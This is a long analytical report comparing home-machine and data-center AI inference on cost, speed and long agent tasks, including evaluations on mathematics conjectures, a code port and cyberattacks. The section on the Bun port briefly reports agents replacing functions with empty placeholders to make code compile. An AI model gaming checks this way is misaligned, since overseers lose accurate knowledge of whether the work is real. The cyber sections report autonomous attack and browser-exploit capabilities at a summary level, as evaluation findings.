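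### More spending or larger tasks

Spending can also rise because models are doing more work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes spending more on the same task from spending more on a larger one. To tell them apart, he compares the AI's cost with the cost of paying a person to do the task.

Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that would take a person an hour, and its successor spends $20 on a job that would take ten hours. The total cost has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs $2 for each hour of human work it replaces, and the same could happen again with a hundred-hour job. If the successor instead spends $20 on the one-hour job to get it right more often, its cost moves closer to that of hiring a person. This kind of gain can continue only until the AI costs more than the person.

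The early ARC-AGI-1 result was clearly of the second kind. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, and o3-preview cost about five times that with 6 samples and about 900 times that with 1,024. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a tenth as much as a person. The benchmarks in Gundlach and colleagues' data didn't change, so the rising frontier costs there also came from heavier spending on the same questions.

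The same reasoning applies to time on a home machine. At 50 tokens a second, a machine writes 180,000 tokens an hour. If a model needs 180,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, the machine keeps pace with a person on jobs of any length, apart from the slowdown from longer contexts. If the model needs ten times as many, the machine takes ten hours to do each hour of human work. Data centers therefore gain an advantage when a model needs more tokens per hour of human work, not simply when tasks are longer.

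### Which savings reach a home machine

Some of the reasons that hosted prices fall also help people who run their own models, and others don't.

| Cause of falling prices | Does a home user benefit? |
|---|---|
| Smaller models with the same ability | Yes, if the model fits in memory |
| Shorter chains of thought | Yes, in full |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, though less than the formula suggests |
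| Compressed or sparse reading of the KV cache | Yes, if the local software supports it |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Partly, since the machine must store every expert |
| Batching across many customers | No, only across the user's own requests |
| Better data-center chips | No |
| Price competition | No |

Shorter reasoning chains are the most valuable of these because they save a home user both time and electricity. For example, Denain says Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

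Mixture-of-experts models have lowered hosted prices more than local prices. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cheapest open-weight models were mixture-of-experts models at high scores and dense models at low scores. The researchers suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size, and they note that routing tokens to experts and balancing their load add overhead that makes small-scale use less efficient.

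Data-center hardware is improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Building more chips accounts for part of the growth in agent capacity, but the gap between the two figures reflects better memory and faster connections between chips. Home users get no comparable improvement until they buy a new machine.

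Competition may account for much of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs for mathematics fell 2.5 times faster a year across all models than across open-weight models alone, which suggests that sellers of closed models were cutting their margins. For science questions, the ratio was only 1.15. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that a company with a new capability can charge extra until rivals catch up, which would explain why costs fall fastest at first. People who run models locally don't pay that premium, so they save nothing when it disappears.

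For local users, the threefold yearly fall from better algorithms is therefore a more realistic figure than 13-fold, though it may still be too high because it includes improvements to server software. A task that today needs 100 times more computation than local hardware can supply would become feasible in about two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, but in just over four years if it improved threefold.

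Gundlach and colleagues sometimes saw the price of an old model go up, usually because the cheapest hosting companies had stopped offering it. Unlike those companies' customers, local users with a copy of the weights can keep running the model at the same cost.

### What a local token costs

The electricity for a million tokens costs

(W / 1,000) · (10⁶ / 3,600v) · c

where W is the machine's power use in watts, v is its speed in tokens per second, and c is the price of a kilowatt-hour. Assume that a DGX Spark uses 200 watts while it works, that it writes 50 tokens a second, and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens then take 5.6 hours and 1.1 kilowatt-hours, or about 22 cents.

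The hardware usually costs more than the electricity. The table adds the two costs, again spreading the Spark's $3,999 price over three years. The last row assumes the Spark handles eight requests at once, at about 300 tokens a second in total, with the same power use.

| How the machine runs | Electricity | Hardware | Total per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, an hour a day | $0.22 | $20.29 | $20.51 |
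| One stream, eight hours a day | $0.22 | $2.54 | $2.76 |
| One stream, day and night | $0.22 | $0.85 | $1.07 |
| Eight streams, day and night | $0.04 | $0.14 | $0.18 |

*À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* cites an index of hosted prices by the data company Silicon Data, which stood at $0.97 per million tokens on September 1, 2026. Hosted prices usually combine input and output, and a home machine reads input very cheaply. With three input tokens for every output token, the mix Zhu uses, and a reading speed of 6,000 tokens a second, the Spark's cost drops to about 27 cents per million tokens if it runs day and night. At an hour a day, the cost is $5.26. It would have to run nearly six hours a day for three years to match the index.

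That comparison is too favorable to the Spark if the index includes models too large for it to run. The Spark does worse in a comparison at equal performance. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 81% on GPQA Diamond at $0.0004 per question. The same amount buys enough electricity for the Spark to generate about 1,800 output tokens with one stream, or 10,800 with eight. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, so even if the machine were free, a local model would have to reach 81% with unusually short reasoning to match Luna's cost.

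People who already own a suitable machine for games or other work can ignore most of the hardware cost. They pay perhaps 22 cents for a million output tokens, and $4.40 for a task that needs 20 million. At 50 tokens a second, though, that task would take four and a half days.

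## Evaluations of long-running agents with large token budgets

A task that needs 20 million tokens would take a home machine days, and some agents now use hundreds of times as many. Data centers should have their biggest advantage on tasks like these, which need a strong model, many tokens and a result within a reasonable time. In most published tests, however, the quality of the model mattered more than the size of the token budget.

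### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom, who runs a website cataloging the problems, picked as the most difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Because a computer can check every attempt, extra inference is most likely to help on tasks like this one.

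Epoch AI tested each model as an agent that could run code, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, and the attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget, so the scores alone can't show whether the models needed a larger budget or more ability.

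A pricing error gave Astra nearly twice its intended budget. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch charged its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had therefore cost $545 to $572 each. With the extra money, Astra disproved one more conjecture at a cost of $405, raising its number of solutions from two to three, though Adamczewski and Bloom left the third out of the official score. This is a small and imperfect test of a larger budget, because the agent's budget display showed more money than it was supposed to have, and the agent may have paced its work accordingly.

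Epoch also made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Here are the results of all the attempts together:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
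| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | (none) | (none) |

Astra solved two conjectures in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000. It solved five in all, and the attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much. The average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

On Nos. 74 and 126, the difference between Astra and the other models was clearly one of quality. Astra solved them in all ten attempts and never spent more than $271. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost about half as much, so its $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens as Astra used in its most expensive solution of either problem, and it still failed. The other models had only one attempt each, but if they were as good as Astra, they wouldn't all have failed at both.

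The budget did matter for Nos. 1, 548 and 571. All four solutions to these problems cost more than $300, and most attempts failed, so a higher spending limit and more attempts both helped.

For the other conjectures, repeating the attempts was a poor use of money. With even a 1.7% chance of success on each of the 172 failed attempts, Astra would have had a 95% chance of solving at least one conjecture. Much larger budgets per attempt might still work, since one solution of No. 1 took 84 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget, because their own runs used a mix of setups and can't show this.

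Some of the money also goes into writing the proof in Lean rather than finding it. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. An agent might have the right idea but run out of money while formalizing it. Someone willing to check an ordinary proof by hand could need far fewer tokens.

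By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. So at least 12 of the conjectures Astra had failed to solve had been solved two months later. Epoch doesn't report what the outside solutions cost, so it's unclear how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

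The 72-hour limit mattered little in these tests, because Astra spent about $15 an hour in most of its successful attempts and at that rate would reach the $300 limit after about 20 hours. None of the five models is available to download, but if a home machine could run an equally good model at a tenth of the speed, Astra's successful attempts would have taken between two days and five weeks. That is an acceptable wait for the answer to a question that has been open for decades.

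### A simulated attack with up to 100 million tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack alone in a simulated company network. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The institute estimates that it would take human experts around 20 hours, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the results.

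| Model | Runs that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | (not given) |

According to the technology news site DIGIT, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The April success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the model can achieve.

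Better models also completed more steps with the same token budget. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* plots steps completed against tokens used. Older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones are still climbing steeply past a million tokens. Another 99 million tokens would probably have helped GPT-4o very little.

The improvement from April to May is uncertain because each version had only ten runs. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least three more runs than the older one about 13% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, reliability per step would only have to rise from about 96% to 98% to raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

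A home machine could process 100 million tokens in a reasonable time if most of them were input. Output made up about 7% of the tokens in Carlini's compiler project and 1% in the Bun port. At those shares, a machine that reads 6,000 tokens a second and writes 50 would need about 10 to 40 hours, although long contexts would slow it down. That is comparable to the 20 hours AISI estimates for a person.

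The bigger obstacle is finding a model that can use those tokens well. On AISI's longer attack, with the same token limit, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6. Models small enough to run on most home machines would presumably do worse.

### Sixty-four agents on one program

Moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust was a different kind of long task because many agents could work on it at once. It began with 1,448 Zig files, and an agent could translate most of them without waiting for the others.

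Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026. Each was a repeating loop in which one agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The work came in stages, each with its own list of things to fix. After the agents had translated the files and untangled the dependencies between the parts, Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software divided among the 64 agents. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes over a million individual checks. Two days after the first complete round of tests, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

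Sumner was the only engineer on the project, but the agents needed a lot of his attention. He spent three hours planning with Claude before translation began, and he monitored the work for most of the 11 days. At one point the agents interfered with each other's saved changes, and at another they replaced functions with empty placeholders to get code to compile. Both times, he changed the instructions for the whole workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

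The port passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. People later found 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and all have since been fixed. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's claim that it was already in everyday use.

This is still a single success that a company employee chose to publish, so it can't show how often such projects fail. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce their successes with AI in mathematics but not their failures, which applies equally here.

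The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or 726 a second. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged only about 11 tokens a second, much less than a good home machine can generate. The project was fast because a data center could serve so many agents at once.

The time estimates for one local machine again assume that it reads 6,000 tokens a second and writes 50 with one stream or 300 with eight. The last row of the table assumes that the machine can't keep its caches and has to reprocess the 72 billion cached tokens.

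| Part of the work | One stream | Eight streams |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 690 million tokens | 160 days | 27 days |
| Reading 5.9 billion new tokens | 11 days | 11 days |
| Total if every cache stays in memory | 171 days | 38 days |
| Total if the machine rereads everything | 310 days | 177 days |

The estimate of 38 days is optimistic. If 64 agents each had a context of 100,000 tokens, their caches would take up 384 GB even at the compact size estimated for Kimi K2.6. Running eight agents at a time would need only 48 GB, but the machine would lose some caches whenever it switched between agents and would have to reread those agents' contexts. A careful user could arrange the work to avoid much of this rereading, so it would probably take between 38 and 177 days.

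All these speeds come from models that fit on a 128 GB machine. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, and a weaker model might need many more tokens or never finish. But with a good enough model, even 177 days would be faster than the year Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed. A group could also buy more machines. Sixteen machines could do the 177 machine-days of work in about 11 days. At $3,999 each, they would cost about $64,000, compared with the $165,000 that the tokens would have cost at Anthropic's list prices.

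### Costly work by open-weight models

People can already use downloadable models for some expensive agent work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours.

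The six results are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because they all relied on the same previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. But the model had to find the flaw again each time, so Epoch's study is still good evidence that an open-weight model can complete a difficult task lasting a day or two.

Spending more didn't make up for GLM-5.3's limits on a harder target. iXBT reports that Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to repeat the Firefox results on Google's Chrome browser and failed. That would have paid for about 100 of the Firefox results. A better model might succeed, but these results don't suggest that GLM-5.3 was close.

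iXBT gives the costs and times but not the hardware. If GLM-5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2, its parameters take up around 380 GB at four bits each, so among local machines only the largest workstations could hold it. A workstation running it at a fifth of the speed of Epoch's setup would need between two and a half and ten days per result.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, is closer to what people can run on hardware they own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which Anthropic had the smaller model complete one security task. It took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous. One success also doesn't show how often the model would fail.

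GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits each, the parameters take up 160 GB, which is too much for one DGX Spark but fits on two linked together. The method used to compress DeepSeek V4 Flash to 81 GB would compress this model to about 91 GB, which would fit on a single 128 GB machine. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the model can still do eight hours of agent work after that much compression, and earlier results on heavily compressed models give some reason to doubt that it can.

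### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

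METR makes six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If h is the time a person needs, the curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

where H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H, the chance of success is one half.

Kimi K2 Thinking is the latest open-weight model in METR's log of updates through May 2026. METR added it in November 2025, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A comment on *How far behind are open models* gives Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from nine months earlier. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached nearly three hours on the same version of the test.

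METR has also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is much smaller than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking and fits on one DGX Spark. In August 2025, METR measured its time horizon at about 45 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, three times as long.

These gaps seem to come mostly from the models themselves and probably not from a lack of tokens. Before publishing a result, METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget. It also looks for a hosting company that runs open-weight models correctly, so it doesn't test them under the memory and speed limits of a home machine.

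The open-weight horizons above are now old and come from METR's earlier set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set, with 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Qwen3.6 27B, which runs on a gaming card, scores well above gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis index, so it might have a longer horizon too. Moonshot has also kept extending how long its Kimi models can usefully work unattended, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026).

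The current gap between open-weight and frontier models is hard to estimate because the best models now exceed the range of METR's test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's figures therefore can't show whether open-weight models have caught up or fallen further behind on long tasks since November 2025.

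### Long tasks on one consumer machine

No published test appears to have had a model work on a hard task for a day or more on a single consumer machine. METR tested gpt-oss-120b, which is small enough to run on such a machine, but most of METR's tasks at the time were short, and the model probably ran on a hosted service.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 80 agents worked for 12 hours each to produce a mathematical proof, using a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. A home machine running eight agents at a time would need ten 12-hour rounds, or five days, if each agent ran as fast as in the experiment. Five days is practical for someone who wants a proof. But the agents worked in teams and shared notes, so running them in separate rounds might change the result.

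A fairly simple direct test would give a 27B model and a frontier model the same day-long tasks, run the small one on a gaming card, and record how much each had finished after a day, a week and a month. If the small model's score were still rising after a week, its owner could get more out of it by waiting. If it stopped rising after a few hours, a faster machine wouldn't help much.

### Which limit came first

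On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A larger budget for extra attempts can make a difference only on the tasks with mixed results. Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures follow the same pattern, but with far more problems that it never solved.

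The table gives the limit that ended each test and the obstacle that someone with one home machine would probably meet first.

| Task | What limited the result | First obstacle at home |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős Nos. 74 and 126, models other than Astra | Model quality | Model quality |
| Erdős Nos. 1, 548 and 571, Astra | Token budget | Model quality |
| Other Erdős conjectures, Astra | Probably model quality | Model quality |
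| Simulated network, Mythos Preview | Token budget and model quality | Model quality |
| Bun port, Claude Fable 5 | None, since it finished | Model quality, then time |
| Firefox, GLM-5.3 | None, since it finished | Memory |
| Chrome, GLM-5.3 | Probably model quality | Memory, then model quality |
| METR's tasks, gpt-oss-120b | Model quality | Model quality |

None of these tests ended because the model ran out of time. Elapsed time mattered most in the Bun port, where Sumner ruled out a rewrite by hand because it would have meant a year without new features or security fixes. Even if a downloadable model becomes good enough for such work and small enough to run at home, the 38 to 177 days that one machine would take may be too long for a program that its developers need to keep changing. The delay would matter less to a mathematician with an open problem, who could leave the machine running.

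## Studies of real workloads on local machines

Open mathematics problems and simulated cyberattacks are a tiny part of what people use AI for. Most requests are much easier. Researchers from Stanford University's Hazy Research group and their co-authors have tried to measure how many requests a local machine could already handle.

### A million questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. Only roughly half of the questions came from real use. These were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, from a collection called WildChat. Most of the rest came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions mainly about science, mathematics and computing. Another 38,500 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects.

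The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token. This definition included gpt-oss-120b, which needs a machine with 128 GB of memory.

The multiple-choice questions had answer keys. For NaturalReasoning, GPT-4o judged whether each reply agreed with a reference answer. Most chat prompts have no single right answer, so GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the reply counted as correct if it won or tied.

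By this standard, local models could answer 88.7% of the questions. But a question counted toward that figure if any one of the local models got it right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, managed 71.3%. Here are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Chat | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
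| gpt-oss-20b | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Any of the local models | 97.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 77.0 |

The last row overstates what a user could get, because nobody can tell in advance which of 20 models will be right. Some of the multiple-choice successes are also due to luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 88% of questions. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the true effect is smaller.

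The 88.3% for NaturalReasoning is doubtful for another reason. A different table shows that 63.0% of the benchmark's questions were solved by at least one local model. That is lower than gpt-oss-20b's own score, so the two tables probably cover different models or samples.

The chat test doesn't separate local models from frontier models. GPT-5 scored seven points below gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because the scores reflected the judge's stylistic preferences more than the models' ability, or because most of the prompts were easy. Almost half of all the prompts were about arts, design, sports, entertainment and media. Reasoning questions show a clearer gap. Local models solved 99% of chat prompts about architecture and engineering but only 41% of reasoning questions in the same field.

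The best guide for someone running one model on a gaming graphics card is gpt-oss-20b's average of 67%, compared with 79% for GPT-5. Both models date from August 2025, and local models have improved a lot since then.

### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy by the chip's average power use. They compared the results across years, using a leading local model and chip from each year. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

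| Year | Model and chip | Correct | Accuracy per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, because accuracy tripled and power use fell by a factor of 1.7. The measure doesn't include response time, so a slow chip can score well. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B got about seven times the accuracy per watt of an M4 Max, but it took 37 seconds per answer, while the M4 Max took 3.5.

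Accuracy per joule is a more useful measure because it counts the energy for the whole answer, and data centers do far better on it. With gpt-oss-120b, NVIDIA's B200 data-center chip got 1.6 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max with one request at a time, and 31 times as much with 64 requests at once.

The researchers also simulated a day of 80 million queries, sending easy ones to small models on M4 Max chips and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. If the software chose the right model for 80% of queries, this used 64% less energy than sending every query to Qwen3-235B. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, which a data center could also run, so the simulation supports using small models more than it supports running them locally.

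### Single questions and agent runs

All these percentages count queries, which vary in size. Suppose that one task in a hundred is an agent run that uses 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary question, which is close to the ratio that Bai and colleagues measured for coding. Agent runs then account for 91% of all tokens, so a local machine that handled the other 99 tasks would process only 9%.

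A single question also doesn't test whether a model can keep track of a long history or recover from its own mistakes. The study excluded prompts longer than 32,000 characters, and an agent may have to handle much more text than that.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test with agents. A compressed version of MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5% of 80 command-line tasks on an M4 Max, while the model completed 39.7% on a server with eight H100 chips. The M4 Max completed nearly as many tasks but took about 11 times as long. The test included no closed frontier model, so it doesn't measure how far local agents trail the best ones.

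### Dividing a task between two models

People don't have to use the same model for a whole task. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, had GPT-4o work with a small local model on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. One question asked for AMD's depreciation and amortization in 2015 as a percentage of revenue. The work goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the question but not the company's annual report. It writes a short program that cuts the report into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as to find the total revenue for 2015. Fewer than 15 lines of code can create hundreds of these jobs.
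2. The user's machine runs the program, and the local model does the jobs in parallel. For each one it either gives an answer, with an explanation and a citation, or abstains because the chunk doesn't contain the information. The software discards the abstentions.
3. GPT-4o reads the remaining answers and combines them. If it still can't answer the question, it writes another round of jobs, perhaps to look more closely at one part of the report.

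The table gives averages over three sets of questions:

| Setup | Correct | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | 23.3 cents |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | none |
| GPT-4o and Llama 8B in an open-ended chat | 63.0% | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-4o and Llama 8B with divided work | 70.9% | 4.2 cents |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3B with divided work | 66.2% | 5.2 cents |

When the 8B model and GPT-4o divided the work, they achieved 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o alone at 5.7 times lower cost. The saving comes mostly from having the local model read about 93,000 input tokens, which would cost 23 cents at GPT-4o's price. Narayan and colleagues counted local computation as free and estimated the extra waiting time without measuring it.

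The open-ended chat did worse because GPT-4o tended to give the local model complicated instructions about long texts. In a separate test, splitting such instructions into single steps raised a 3B model's accuracy by 56 points.

GPT-4o is now an old baseline. A current local model might match its 72.4% alone, while a current frontier model would probably score higher. The 97.9% is therefore a poor guide to how close a divided system would come to the frontier in 2026. The questions also suit this method unusually well because the facts they need are in separate places, whereas a long proof would be much harder to split up.

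### Tuning in the cloud, running at home

In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) use a frontier model only to set up a local system, which then runs its own model without the cloud. They first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two personal assistants that usually rely on cloud models. With nothing else changed, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Adapting the prompts, tools and settings to the small model recovered 77% of the loss on PinchBench, a set of 23 office and coding tasks, and 57% on GAIA, which requires web research and multi-step reasoning.

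In a fuller version of the process, a frontier model reads records of the local model's failures, groups them by cause and proposes changes, which can include retraining. The software keeps a change only if it reduces the targeted group of failures and makes no other group more than slightly worse. This version cost about $16 in fees per benchmark. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's average over eight benchmarks from 67.4% to 82.3%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 83.5%.

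That comparison makes the small model look better than it should, because the researchers tuned it for each benchmark separately, partly using examples from standard benchmarks, and didn't tune Claude in the same way. They also acknowledge that some cloud models scored unexpectedly low, which they attribute to incomplete connections to tools. GPT 5.4's score of 33% on GAIA, slightly below the untuned Qwen3.5-9B's, looks like an example.

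Gemma 4 26B, another local model, scored 99% on programming-contest problems, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the problems date from early 2025 and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, so the model may have seen them in training. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan's retrospective on their own work, still concludes that coding and browser-based agent tasks favor the cloud.

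Both projects combine local and cloud models, but Minions leaves users more dependent on the cloud. Although its local model reads most of the text, the user needs GPT-4o for every question, so OpenAI keeps control of access. OpenAI sees only the question and some extracts, which helps privacy but could make misuse harder to spot. With OpenJarvis, the user needs the frontier model only during tuning, and the model's owner can't take back the improvement afterwards.

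### What people send to models

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter. OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models from many companies, so it has a commercial interest in how people see this market. The average prompt grew roughly fourfold, according to Antoine Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*. A summary by Empirical Economics of AI reports that programming prompts averaged more than 20,000 tokens and that reasoning models accounted for over half of all use by late 2025. Open-weight models handled about 30% of tokens, and around half of their work was roleplay.

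A good home machine can process a 20,000-token prompt in a few seconds, but agent jobs are harder because each one may involve hundreds of these prompts.

OpenRouter's data also show a falling share for models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that these data miss the people with the most reason to use a small model, because a model running on someone's own laptop sends nothing through OpenRouter. The decline could mean that small models are losing users, or that users are running them on their own machines. Use of models with 15 to 70 billion parameters grew a lot over the same period, and that group includes the 27B and 32B models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

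### Rare and difficult tasks

None of these studies covers the tasks on which frontier capability matters most. A random sample of chat prompts will contain few serious attempts to prove an open conjecture or find a new flaw in a browser, and a success on one would count the same as a good answer to a recipe request. People also tend not to ask a chatbot for things they expect it to get wrong, so old prompts are a poor record of what they would want from a better model.

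Even in these studies, local models do worst on the hardest questions. *Intelligence per Watt* sorted a sample of reasoning problems by the size of model needed to solve them. On the hardest 134 problems, about a sixth of the sample, local models' success rate rose only from 3% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The rate is low partly by definition, because the group consists of problems that the 2025 models generally couldn't solve.

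GAIA gives better evidence. After all the tuning in OpenJarvis, Qwen3.5-9B still scored only 47% on it, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers doubt that any configuration would give a 9B model the reasoning ability it needs. But GAIA's questions have known answers and a two-hour limit, while Astra's successful attempts at Erdős's conjectures took between 5 and 84 hours.
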